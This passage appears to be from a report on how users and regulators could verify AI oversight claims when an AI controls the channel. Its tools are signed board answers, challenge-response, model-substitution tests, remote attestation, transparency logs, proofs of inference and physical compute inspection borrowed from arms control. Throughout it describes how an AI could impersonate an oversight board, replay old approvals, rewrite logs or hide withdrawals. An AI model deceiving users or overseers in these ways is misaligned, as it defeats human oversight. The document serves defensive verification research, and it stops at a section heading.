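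By December 2026 the pledge had led to four limited pilots at OpenAI. Apollo's pilot cannot finish before March 2027 if it runs for the full four months. The published tasks of OpenAI's assessors do not include checking whether the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee reads or acts on their findings. At Anthropic, METR had by then completed its 11-week study of the pace of research, using data the company supplied.

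### What staff can add

Employees can tell an investigator about things that nobody wrote down. An engineer may remember that a manager overruled a warning, or know that the minutes describe a discussion that never took place. An AI that could rewrite every log would find it much harder to change what 20 people remember. Staff also "help you find your blind spots," in Von Arx's words, which helps outsiders decide what to ask for.

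Employees' accounts need checking too. An employee may know only part of the story, hold a grudge or have relied on a summary that the AI wrote. The best testimony often leads an investigator to a message or test result that she can examine herself.

At the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research.

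Both men linked their dismissal to their contact with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that in his exit call OpenAI said it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post that appears in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed he was really fired because he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

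Wang said instead that OpenAI had dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for her work and could not get the IT department to remove it.

OpenAI denied punishing anyone for raising safety concerns. In an October 9 statement, which appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, the company said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. It also referred to a breach of trust that went beyond what the three fired researchers had described. OpenAI told the US public radio network NPR, whose report KJZZ carried, that the three had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group.

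Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right. The two sides seem to agree that contact with an outside organisation played some part. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report, based on unnamed sources, that OpenAI accused the three of sharing confidential information with an outside organisation. The dispute is over whether the researchers shared anything they should not have, and whether that was the real reason OpenAI dismissed them. An independent investigator would want to see the policy, the messages and how OpenAI had treated other employees in similar cases. METR, which might know what Korbak told it, declined to comment.

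Korbak and Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed an agreement with METR the following month, which is evidence against a complete break, but the agreement does not show that employees feel free to talk to METR's staff.

The dismissals may discourage such conversations even if OpenAI had good reasons for them. Suppose a company's safety committee approves every release without reading the test results, and 20 employees know this. If each has an independent 10% chance of telling an outside assessor, there is only a 12% chance that all 20 stay silent. An assessor who starts 50% confident in the committee, and assumes that nobody would make a false complaint, could raise her confidence to 89% after hearing no complaints. If fear reduced each employee's chance of speaking to 1%, the chance that all 20 stay silent would be 82%, and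 the same silence would raise her confidence only to 55%.

Silence is much weaker evidence of good governance in a company where employees are afraid. Public dissent does not reliably show how afraid they are. More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter in July calling for slower development, but signing a letter with a thousand others is safer than telling an assessor about a particular manager's decision.

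The terms of the November pilots make it harder for employees to talk privately with assessors. If an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they can discuss anything substantive. OpenAI says this kind of process lets assessors obtain official statements about what they have learned informally. That could help them correct a misunderstanding, but an employee with a complaint about her managers would have to let the company know she was talking to Apollo. A confidential route to the assessors, with OpenAI checking only the final report for trade secrets, would protect her better and still let the company correct errors.

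## Can a proof be trusted when the AI's own channel delivers it?

A digital signature can prove who wrote a message even if an adversary delivers it. An oversight board could therefore sign its answers to a user and send them through the chat window of the AI it oversees. The AI could refuse to deliver a message, but it could not change one without the user noticing. Signed messages are the main exception to the rule that evidence from the AI's channel is worth little, and the exception applies only if the user already has the board's true public key.

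### A signed answer from the board

A digital signature depends on two large numbers, called keys, that a program generates together. The board keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. The board's software signs a statement by combining it with the private key to produce another number, the signature. Anyone with the public key can check whether the signature matches the statement. If the AI changes "may not release" to "may release", the check fails, and nobody knows a practical way to forge a signature without the private key.

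An old signature can still mislead. Suppose the board signed "We oversee this system" in March and the company dissolved the board in June. In November the AI could show the user the March statement, and the signature would pass. This is a replay attack. The usual defence is a challenge, a random number that the user makes up for the occasion:

1. The user rolls a die 50 times and types the results into the chat with her question, such as "Did you approve the version now in service?"
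2. The AI forwards both to the board.
3. Someone at the board writes an answer and signs it together with her question and the 50 numbers.
4. The AI delivers the signed answer.
5. The user checks the signature against the board's public key, on a device that the AI does not control, and confirms that the question and numbers are hers.

There are about 8 × 10^38 possible sequences of 50 rolls, so the board could not have signed her sequence in advance. If the check passes, someone with the board's private key answered after she rolled the die. The board also signs her question because otherwise the AI could ask the board an easier question and attach the reply to hers.

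A signed receipt would have helped Allan Brooks when he asked ChatGPT to prove that it had reported their conversation. If OpenAI's safety staff had signed a receipt for each report, ChatGPT could not have invented one that passed a signature check. It could still have claimed that a receipt was on its way, but Brooks would have known that he did not have one yet.

A missing reply is harder to interpret, because the AI may have withheld it or the board may be slow. The user can then write to the board by post.

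The board also has to protect its private key. If the key sits on a server where an AI drafts and signs routine replies, a valid signature shows only that the server signed. Giving each of seven members a separate key on a separate device would be safer. The board could then require signatures from a majority of four keys, so a thief with one key could not impersonate it.

### The user must already have the right key

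If the user gets the board's public key from the AI, the AI can generate its own pair of keys, give her the public one and sign every answer with the private one. All her checks will pass, even though the board took no part in the exchange.

The AI can deceive the user and the board at once by impersonating each to the other. When the user asks whether the board approved the current version, the AI answers yes as the board, signing with its own key. Meanwhile, it writes to the board in her name to ask when the next public meeting is, so the board's files show that she wrote and received a reply. She and a board member would soon discover the deception if they met, but neither can detect it from the messages alone.

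*Secure Computation Without Authentication* (Barak, Canetti and colleagues, 2005) shows how much an adversary in this position can do. The participants want to carry out a joint computation over a network where the adversary can alter any message. The adversary can always cut them off from one another and deal with each separately, because none of them can distinguish this from a real conversation with the others. But a suitable protocol can prevent every other attack.

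In the protocol, each participant first creates a pair of keys and sends the public key to everyone else. Each then signs the full list of public keys it received, sends out the signature, and stops if anyone else's list is different. Two honest participants who received each other's real keys now have a secure connection, and the adversary can only deliver or block their messages. If they did not receive the real keys, they are in separate conversations. The adversary can use what it learns in one conversation when it starts the next, but cannot otherwise make one depend on the other. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, Barak and colleagues prove that this works for any computation the participants could feasibly carry out, however many of them are dishonest.

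The user can therefore make sure that she is talking to the same party throughout, but not that this party is the board. Barak and colleagues call the first session authentication and the second entity authentication. Giving everyone the same trustworthy random number in advance does not provide entity authentication, because it does not identify anyone.

Adding more honest people does not solve the problem either. If a seven-member board meets only through a messaging system run by the AI, the AI could put four members in one meeting and three in another, and impersonate the absent members in each. All seven could be honest and still leave believing that the full board had voted. They could prevent this by meeting in one room, or by exchanging public keys in person beforehand.

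The user needs a trust anchor, something she already has good reason to rely on. The board could print its public key in its annual report or read it out at a public meeting. Because keys are long, she can instead compare a fingerprint, a code of perhaps 64 characters calculated from the key. She can also use one trusted key to verify others. If she has the regulator's public key, the regulator can sign a statement that gives the board's key, and the AI can safely deliver that statement too. Web browsers work this way, starting from a list of trusted certificate authorities that comes with the browser or operating system. A password that she and the board agreed on in person would also work as an anchor.

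Each anchor requires her to trust somebody, such as the regulator's staff or the company that made her phone. But she can choose someone who has nothing to do with the AI.

### A signature does not make a statement true

A valid signature shows that the holder of a key signed a statement and that nobody has changed it since. The statement may still be false, because the board could be mistaken or its members could be managers who sign whatever the company drafts.

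Suppose a real board would sign a confirmation of its oversight with probability 0.9, and a board of compliant managers would do so with probability 0.6. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so a signed confirmation would raise a user's confidence that the board really exercises its powers from 50% to 60%. The signature would be much stronger evidence that the board exists at all. If the user had the right public key from the regulator, she could be nearly certain that somebody holds the board's private key and is answering letters.

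If the AI wrote the text that the board signs, the signature proves that the board approved the text, but the facts in the text are still evidence from the AI's own channel.

The AI can also mislead by choosing which genuine documents to deliver. It might pass on the board's signed approval from March and leave out the signed withdrawal from October. The user can reduce this risk by asking the board for its latest decision and including a new challenge.

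### Comparing a model's answers with a reference

Even if the board truthfully confirms that it approved version 5.2, the user still has to find out whether that version is the one answering her, which is the problem of coverage.

Asking a model to identify itself does not work. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that models gave reliable answers about their size or numerical precision less than 5% of the time. Other companies' models usually claimed to be Meta's Llama when instructed to.

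Researchers have had more success by comparing outputs statistically. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, sent the same prompts to a commercial service and to a reference copy of the model it claimed to provide. Two replies from one model usually differ, because the model picks its words partly at random, so the test compares whole collections of replies. It counts the positions at which two replies have the same token, or word fragment, and calculates:

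matches within the reference sample + matches within the service's sample − 2 × matches between the two

For example, two reference replies might match at 20 positions on average, two of the service's replies also at 20, and a reference reply and a service reply at 14. The result is then 20 + 20 − (2 × 14) = 12. If both samples came from the same model, the result should be close to zero. The tester shuffles the replies between the two samples many times and recalculates the result each time to see how large it could be by chance.

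In the summer of 2024 Gao and colleagues tested 31 services offering four Llama models and found that 11 served models that differed from the versions Meta had released. With about ten replies to each of 25 prompts, their test typically had a 77% chance of detecting a changed model. Each audit cost less than a dollar. A difference does not prove fraud, since the provider may have compressed the model to save memory or added a watermark.

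A dishonest provider can also make the test much weaker. Cai and colleagues found that the test did no better than chance when the provider used a compressed model for only 20% of replies. A provider could instead recognise the auditor's prompts and send those to the genuine model.

Honest providers can also be hard to tell from dishonest ones, because they use different settings and seldom publish them. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, measures how surprising each reply would be if the claimed model had written it. A change of settings tends to shift every reply's score, while occasional substitution makes a few replies stand out. The test adjusts for the common shift, then counts the replies that still score more than three standard deviations above what is expected from the claimed model. With 200 requests, it had at least a 69% chance of detecting substitution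 in 10% of replies in 13 of 16 settings. It wrongly flagged honest providers at most 7% of the time.

The test did worst when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, on the developer's own platform and with ordinary user settings. In that case it never caught 10% substitution, even with 400 requests. This result matters most for governance because a developer that replaces an approved version with a slightly different one may be harder to catch than a reseller that swaps in a cheap rival model.

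*API-TAIL* also requires the claimed model's weights, which outsiders do not have for closed models such as GPT-6 Astra. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) instead compares a reseller's service with the developer's official one. It asks about facts so obscure that the official model barely knows them or repeatedly gives the same wrong answer. Other models are less likely to make the same mistakes. In laboratory trials, the method caught all 155 substitutions that could have benefited a reseller and raised no false alarms in 16 checks of genuine services. It then flagged 7 of 28 real-world services. After the reference answers had been collected, an audit of GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67.

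Model substitution seems to be common at some unofficial resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested the identity of 24 model services from three of these resellers, and 11 failed. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through the official service and about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues caution that a match with another model is evidence of substitution but not proof, and that a pass covers only the period of the test.

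These studies of closed models treat the developer's official service as the reference, but a governance auditor needs to check that service itself. If the developer switched to an unapproved version, an honest reseller would switch with it, and the two would still match. An auditor can avoid this by collecting reference answers from the approved model during the audit, keeping them secret, and later comparing them with the public service's answers.

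The secrecy matters because a provider may try to game the test. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) distinguishes providers that ignore audits, providers that filter out known test prompts, and providers that imitate the claimed model's pattern of answers. It counters filtering by generating new everyday questions for each audit, but does not claim to defeat imitation. In *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026), a trusted auditor holds secret test material and checks only output that ordinary users can see, so the user has to trust the auditor to keep that material secret.

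### Remote attestation and Apple's servers

Remote attestation examines the machine instead of its answers. A hardware component in the machine signs a statement about which software is running. Apple uses this in Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. As Apple described the system in 2024, a request goes through these steps:

1. For each release of the server software, Apple calculates a measurement, a short code that would change if anyone altered the software, and enters it in a public log.
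2. When a server starts, its security hardware measures the software as it loads.
3. The hardware signs the measurement, together with an encryption key for that server, using a private key designed never to leave the chip.
4. The user's phone checks the signature against Apple's certificates and confirms that the measurement matches a release in the log.
5. If both checks pass, the phone encrypts the request so that only a server that passed can read it.

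This is much like the exchange with the board, except that a chip signs the answer. The phone can receive the statement over any network because it already holds a trust anchor from Apple. In other attestation systems, the user's device also sends a random challenge to rule out replays.

Apple built Private Cloud Compute to protect users' privacy, so its attestation gives no information about a safety board. But a board could use the same method to show that the running system is the version it approved. The board would sign that version's measurement, and the user's device would check that the server reported the same one. Cai and colleagues point out that the measurement must include the model's weights as well as the software that runs them. It should also include the standing instructions and safety filters, because a company can change a system's behaviour by editing these alone. Attestation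 could have shown readers, for example, whether Grok was using the instructions that xAI published.

This protection slows the model modestly. Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model on an Nvidia chip with and without it. The protected version handled 3% less text per second with 64 requests at once, and 15% less with a single request.

The user still has to trust the hardware maker, and in Private Cloud Compute, Apple makes the phone, the server chips and the software, and also runs the log. She also has to trust that someone competent has inspected the software, because a measurement identifies a program without showing what it does. Apple promised to publish each release for inspection within 90 days of entering it in the log, so a phone could accept software that outsiders had not yet examined.

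In 2025, researchers published physical attacks on hardware attestation that let someone with access to a server extract secrets or forge its attestations. Intel and AMD responded that their products were not designed to prevent such attacks. This leaves a gap in governance, because the company being checked usually has access to the servers or can get it from the data centre's operator. Site visits could help close that gap.

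Attestation also covers only the server that answers. The developer may have other servers running a version that no board has seen. The approved software could forward her request to one of them, so whoever inspects the code needs to check for forwarding.

### Public logs

Apple's log is a transparency log, a public list that can grow but from which nobody can remove an entry unnoticed. The operator calculates a code for each entry, then keeps combining codes in pairs until one code, called the root, represents the whole list. Changing any entry changes the root. The operator can prove that an entry is in a list of a million by supplying only about 20 codes, which the user's software combines with the entry's own code to recalculate the root. A similar proof shows that today's list contains all of yesterday's entries. Browsers already use such logs to catch fraudulent website certificates.

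A board could record every approval and withdrawal in a log like this. If the AI delivered the March approval, the user could ask for proof that the log contained no later decision about the same version. She would also need a recent root, because otherwise the AI could show her the log as it stood in April.

The operator might still keep two versions of the log and show each to different people. This is the attack that Barak and colleagues describe, except that the operator separates users instead of board members. Users can expose it by comparing roots through a channel that the operator does not control. A newspaper could print the root each week, or several independent organisations could each sign the root they had seen.

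A log preserves false entries just as it preserves true ones. It is still useful because critics can find the false entries later, and the board cannot deny having made them.

### Proofs of computation

Cryptography can also show, without special hardware, that a particular model produced a particular answer. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. It then sends each answer with a proof that the committed model produced it from the user's prompt. The user can check the proof without having the weights or repeating the calculation. The AI can deliver the proof because altering it would make the check fail.

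The obstacle has been the amount of computation that proofs require. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues report in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) that producing a full proof typically takes at least 1,000 times as much work as the original calculation. An earlier system, zkLLM, needed about 15 minutes to produce a proof for one answer from a model with 13 billion parameters.

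Full proofs have since become much faster. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a paper from the company MoonMath.ai, describes a system that proves a whole reply, including the random choice of words. Anthropic has built another, called FlashProve, which Solberg describes as a concurrent project. The table gives the overhead of both systems and of two lighter methods that check only part of the work, one from *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) and the other from Anchuri and colleagues.

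| System | What it checks | Reported cost | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sable | All of a reply from an open model with 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds on one chip for 4,096 tokens; 6.4 cents | The proof reveals information about the model's calculations |
| FlashProve, according to Solberg | By default, one token from an open model with 400 billion parameters | One chip handles about 111 tokens a second, working in batches | It does not check the random choice of words |
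| IMMACULATE | A random sample of requests | Under 1% of the service's capacity | It can miss rare substitutions |
| Anchuri and colleagues' method | Random paths through the model's calculation | Milliseconds | It is designed to catch models that behave very differently |

Proving a reply with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as generating it. This is far below the earlier overhead but still too slow for every chat message. A proof for 4,096 tokens is about 135 megabytes and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core. Solberg estimates that proofs of this kind would reveal a closed model's weights after about 20,000 uses, so Sable suits open models for now. FlashProve hides the weights, and its proofs are about 19 megabytes.

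Sable also requires the company to serve a slightly different model. Ordinary AI hardware rounds numbers in ways that vary from run to run, but a proof needs arithmetic that gives the same result every time, so Solberg replaces the original with a version that uses only whole numbers. In one test, the two versions had the same top choice for the next token 86% of the time. For the models Solberg compared, scores on two standard tests stayed within two percentage points of the original. A board that had approved the original would still need to test the whole-number version before the proof could count as evidence of coverage.

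The cheaper methods save money by checking less. In IMMACULATE, the company records details of each calculation before it knows which requests an auditor will pick, and then has to prove its calculations for those requests. Guo and colleagues consider a company that cheats on 10% of requests and a check that catches only 1% of the bad replies. The auditor then needs to check about 3,000 requests for a 95% chance of catching the company. A service that handles billions of requests could easily afford that many checks.

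Guo and colleagues assume that the company cheats to save money, and therefore cheats often. If it instead used an unapproved model for one request in 100,000, perhaps only for requests from a particular government office, the auditor would need about 30 million requests at the same rate of detection. An auditor who suspected this would do better to test requests from that office.

Anchuri and colleagues' method starts from a random part of the model's output and works back to the prompt, checking one small calculation against the committed weights at each step. If a different model produced the reply, some of these checks should fail. In their experiments, the method caught every substitution of a very different model, but it does not prove that the whole calculation was correct. Other groups are reducing the time that verification adds. *TensorCommitments* (2026) adds about 1% to the time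 a 13-billion-parameter model takes to answer, and *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer of a model separately, so many machines can work on a proof at once.

Even a perfect proof that the committed model wrote "A safety board oversees me" would not make that claim about governance any more likely to be true. For the proof to help show that the board's oversight covers the model that answered, the board would have to sign the commitment to the weights it had approved. The user would then know that the approved model had answered, provided the signature was genuine and the board's members had looked at the right model.

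### Who checks the checking software?

All these methods require software to check a signature, a measurement or a proof, and that software might be faulty or corrupt. In *Frontier Questions 001*, a post on a European Commission discussion site, Amberg asks who verifies the programs that companies now use to enforce their AI rules and record compliance. A reader replied that adding a new layer of verifiers risks an infinite regress, and recommended treating the programs like any other security-critical software.

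Careful reading of the code may not be enough. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described an attack that uses a compiler, the program that turns the source code programmers write into a form a computer can run. Thompson altered a compiler so that it added a secret password whenever it compiled the Unix login program. He also made it add both alterations whenever it compiled a new copy of itself. He could then delete the alterations from the compiler's source code, and each new compiler would still contain them. Someone who read the source code of the compiler and the login program would find nothing wrong.

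David A. Wheeler's 2009 dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, shows how to detect this attack with a second compiler from an independent source:

1. Use the second compiler to compile the suspect compiler's source code. The result should behave as the source code specifies, although its contents will differ from the suspect's because another compiler made it.
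2. Use that result to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the new program with the suspect compiler, bit by bit.

If the suspect compiler is clean and compiling always gives the same result from the same source, the two compiled versions will be identical. If it contains Thompson's alterations, they will differ, because the second compiler never added them. Wheeler tried the method on four compilers, including the widely used GCC, and it exposed the one that another researcher, Wolfgang Goerigk, had corrupted on purpose in earlier work.

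The second compiler may have faults, or even a secret password of its own, so long as it does not contain the same hidden alteration. The user can therefore escape the regress by checking one imperfect tool against another. But a match shows only that the compiler corresponds to its source code, so somebody still has to read that code.

A user can apply the same idea to the board's signature by checking it with two programs from different makers on two devices. Suppose there is a 5% chance that someone has tampered with each program. If the risks are unrelated, the chance that both are compromised is 0.25%. If the same AI wrote both programs, it might have put the same flaw in each, and the chance could be close to 5%.

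Mathematical proof can replace some of this trust. According to Solberg, Anthropic used Lean, a program for checking mathematical proofs, to verify the design of FlashProve. Its engineers have tested the software that implements the design but have not proved it correct. A mistake in that software could let a false proof pass, so it would help if a second team wrote its own checker from the published design.

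The user eventually has to accept a few things without further proof, such as a key's fingerprint on paper and a device she believes the AI has not reached. A board can help by printing its key's fingerprint in reports that libraries keep, where no later AI system could change it.

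## Can physical inspection check what the software reports?

Physical inspection can show how much computing took place at a site. With equipment that engineers have yet to finish, it could also show which models ran there. A large AI system needs thousands of chips, as well as electricity, cables and staff. An AI that controls a company's software can change the logs of these, but not the reading on a meter it has no connection to.

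### What a meter can reveal

Suppose a company tells a regulator that a hall of 10,000 AI chips stood idle last night. If each chip draws 700 watts when busy and 100 watts when idle, the chips drew either 7 megawatts or 1. An inspector with a meter on the hall's supply cable can tell which. An AI that secretly used the chips could delete every record of the work, but the electricity would still have passed through the cable.

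The inspector also has to control how the reading reaches her. If it passes through building management software that the AI runs, the reading is in-channel evidence. She can avoid this by reading the dial herself or running a separate line from the meter to her office.

Even an accurate power reading can mislead an inspector if the company lies about what the chips were doing. If the company says they spent the night forecasting the weather, she would expect a reading of 7 megawatts, and she could get that reading even if half the chips were training an unapproved model. To find that out, she would have to work out how much computing the forecasts needed.

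Most research on physical checks concerns an inspector who distrusts the chips' owner, which may be a rival government. The owner is usually the harder opponent, because it can open the machines and choose the guards, while an AI has only the access its software gives it. A check the owner can't defeat should therefore also work against the AI, unless the inspector's own equipment depends on AI.

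### Four goals and six layers

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider how governments could check each other's compliance with rules on AI models, data and code. They limit the question to large-scale computing, meaning thousands of advanced chips running for several months. Each organisation would first declare which chips it owns and how it uses them. The inspector would then have to establish four things:

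- The chips did the work that the organisation declared.
- The declared models, data and code follow the rules, for example by passing a required safety test.
- The declared data centres did no other large-scale work.
- The organisation has no hidden data centres.

Someone trying to cheat needs to defeat the inspector on only one of these four, so the arrangement is about as strong as its weakest part. If a safety board has approved version 5.2 of a model, the four together would show whether that approval covers everything the company runs at scale.

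Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle achieve all four goals. The AAL-4 audits that Brundage and colleagues propose would also need hardware checks of this kind.

| Layer | What it observes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The code and data that a chip runs | Researchers have often broken such features, and the inspector may not trust the chip's maker |
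| Network taps | Data passing between chips or servers | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chips |
| Analog sensors | Power use, temperature and electromagnetic signals | Small violations can hide within the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | What staff choose to report | The organisation may involve only a few loyal people |
| Staff interviews | What staff reveal, including by contradicting one another | Staff may lie convincingly |
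| National intelligence | Informants, intercepted messages and computer records | Third parties cannot easily check the findings |

The chip layer, which includes remote attestation, gives the most detail about a computation, but the machine being inspected also produces the evidence. A hardware flaw may be impossible to repair, and replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each, for example, would cost $120 billion. Taps and sensors avoid this difficulty because they are separate devices that engineers can design mainly for security. But the inspector then has to infer what the chips are doing "from the outside". For the sensor layer, she would also rerun random parts of the declared work on chips she trusts, then check whether the electricity used matches the total work declared.

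The last three layers rely on how hard it is for many people to keep a secret. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254. Staff can also expose attempts to defeat the technical layers. A government might hide a data centre from satellites by building it underwater, but it would probably have to hire one of the few companies that can do this, and someone there might reveal it. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors meet staff regularly in person, so that an employer cannot easily suppress a report.

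Automation could weaken all three layers. If AI does most of the engineering, fewer people will know enough to report a violation. Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain, such as managers and building maintenance staff, but a technician who replaces cables may not know which model is running.

Governments could start using the staff-based layers fairly soon. Baker and colleagues think a determined cheat could probably get around the chip, tap and sensor layers until researchers make substantial progress on them.

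### From data centre to verdict

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a detailed system built around network taps. Engineers would add it to existing data centres within weeks or months, at less than 10% of the cost of the hardware it monitors and ideally less than 1%. A single user's request would pass through it like this:

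1. The request enters a group of servers through a cable, and the answer leaves the same way. A tap on the cable copies all the traffic.
2. The tap converts the traffic into hashes, short codes that would change if anyone altered the data. It does not interpret the contents.
3. The hashes leave through an optical fibre that splits in two, so the owner and the inspector receive the same codes. The owner recalculates them to make sure the tap has leaked nothing else, and keeps the original data.
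4. Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random. The owner must feed the data behind them into an isolated set of computers inside the data centre, at least one chosen by each side and one by a third party.
5. Each computer checks the data against the hashes, reruns the AI's work and compares the result with the recorded answer.
6. Each computer checks whether the work followed the rules, for example whether the model was on an approved list.
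7. If the computers agree, they release a brief verdict to both sides.

As in IMMACULATE, the owner must commit to its records before it knows which ones the inspector will pick. If an AI later rewrote a record, it would no longer match the hash the inspector already holds. The number of checks does not have to grow with the size of the data centre. If the inspector checks 3,000 randomly chosen requests with a method that would catch any violation, and finds none, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of all requests broke the rules.

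Rerunning a large model requires fast chips, which the two sides may not fully trust. Cankaya would therefore give those chips the input but not the recorded answer, so that a compromised chip could not simply copy it. A simpler, more secure device would then compare the chips' answer with the recorded one.

If the owner cannot produce data that matches a hash, it fails the check. Other problems are harder to interpret. A rerun might give a different answer because the owner lied about the model or because a stray particle flipped a bit in memory. The system would deter nobody if the owner could dismiss every mismatch as a fault, and the agreement would soon collapse if the inspector treated every mismatch as cheating. Cankaya says both sides need to agree beforehand on how to investigate such problems, but leaves the details open.

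Many of the parts exist, but the complete system is still a proposal.

| Part | What exists | What engineers still have to develop |
|---|---|---|
| Network taps | Stock exchanges use them to record trading traffic | A version whose processors check one another, and a secure way to install it |
| Fibre splitters and one-way links | Ordinary optical components that both sides can inspect | Links that combine them and survive attacks by either side |
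| Exact reruns | A proof of concept with a 4-billion-parameter model | A version fast enough for routine audits |
| Isolated auditing computers | Nuclear inspection systems that show only a pass or fail | A programmable version that protects both sides |
| AI "inspector agents" | A demonstration that distinguished training from ordinary use | Resistance to deliberate deception |
| Barriers to hidden signals | Shielded rooms for government secrets | Shielding that factories can mass-produce for data centres |

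The last part matters because the owner could try to communicate with the servers without the cable, for instance by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya considers it unrealistic to block such signals completely and aims to keep them below a few kilobits per second. The system also needs guards, cameras and occasional inspections, so the inspector still has to trust some people.

### Instruments that belong to the inspected state

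Cankaya's design avoids any chip that both sides would have to trust, partly because of experience in nuclear arms control. Researchers in that field spent three decades trying to build electronic instruments that rival states could both trust, and Cankaya says they succeeded only with extremely simple ones.

An inspector needs to confirm that an object is a real warhead, but its owner, known as the host, must not let her learn its design. The host may therefore insist on supplying the measuring instrument. The instrument usually has an information barrier, which processes the secret measurements and shows the inspector only a green or red light. Physics World's *Nuclear inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* explains that either side could abuse such a device. The inspector might use it to extract secrets, and the host might make it show green for a harmless object. An inspector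 looking at the host's green light is in much the same position as a user reading an AI's assurance that a board oversees it.

Arms-control experts distinguish two processes for building trust in an instrument. *Authentication Procedures* (Kouzes, Bratcher and colleagues, 2001) defines authentication as the process by which the inspector gains confidence that the instrument's report reflects the true state of the object. Through certification, the host makes sure that the instrument will not reveal secrets. An instrument can easily satisfy one side and fail the other. For example, a sealed box that always showed green would reveal none of the host's secrets, but it would give the inspector no information about the object.

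To authenticate an instrument, the inspector needs to know that its design is sound, that the builders followed the design, that the instrument works, and that it has no hidden features. She can test it on known radioactive sources, compare its parts with the documents, seal it against tampering, and take a duplicate home. Kouzes and colleagues recommend simple components, even an older processor if a newer one has unneeded features. They add that confidence can approach 100% but never reach it, and that each further gain costs more.

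The host and the inspector each want to be the last to examine the instrument in private, because the inspector worries that the host will tamper with it and the host worries that the inspector will add a transmitter. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) proposes that the two sides design the instrument together and that the host certify several identical copies. The inspector would then pick one at random for the inspection and at least one other to take apart at home.

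Suppose the host makes ten copies, and the inspector randomly picks one to use and another to take home to a laboratory that can detect any tampering. If the host tampered with all ten, she would find out. Its best strategy is to tamper with five, which gives it about a 28% chance that she uses a corrupt copy and takes home a clean one. If she took two home, its best chance would fall to 17.5%. A regulator could use the same method to check monitoring devices that an AI company supplied.

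### Comparing warheads without measuring them

*A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2012) proposed avoiding the secret measurement. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In the paper's example, Alice wants to prove to Bob that two bags hold the same number of marbles without telling him the number.

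Alice prepares ten pairs of buckets. She puts the same number of marbles in both buckets of a pair, choosing a new random number for each pair. Bob picks nine pairs and counts them. If they all match, Alice pours one of her two bags of marbles into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts the totals. If the totals are equal, the bags held the same number of marbles, but Bob cannot tell what that number was because he does not know how many marbles were already in the buckets. If Alice had made one pair unequal to hide a difference between the bags, there would be only a 10% chance that Bob left that pair for last.

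For warheads, neutrons take the place of marbles. The inspector has one warhead that she already accepts as genuine, called the template, and wants to know whether a second object matches it. A machine fires neutrons through each object at a bank of detectors. The counts would normally form an image of the design, so the host secretly preloads the detectors with the negative of that image, starting the count higher where it expects fewer neutrons. If the object is genuine, every detector ends with about the same total, and the inspector sees a blank image. If it is a fake, the image and its negative do not cancel out, and the inspector sees the difference.

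The host could try to load a negative that matches the fake. To prevent this, the host prepares several sets of detectors, and the inspector randomly chooses which set to use with which object. Glaser (2015) puts the inspector's confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five. A cheating host with an even chance of escaping detection in each round would get through all five about 3% of the time.

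The three researchers found in simulations that the method could detect the removal of 800 grams of plutonium. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014) reported further calculations showing that it could distinguish altered objects well while revealing no information about the design. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) described a later physical version that used detectors without electronics, so that the host could not tamper with them electronically once the inspector had chosen a set, and the inspector could not electronically read the secret negative.

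*Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017), which tested another way of comparing warheads with a template, notes that every measurement in such a scheme is only as useful as the template is authentic. If the host supplied a fake template, a second fake would match it. The template is therefore a trust anchor, like the board's public key, and the inspector must get it by a route she already trusts, such as choosing a warhead at random from a missile on active duty.

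### Where the comparison with AI fails

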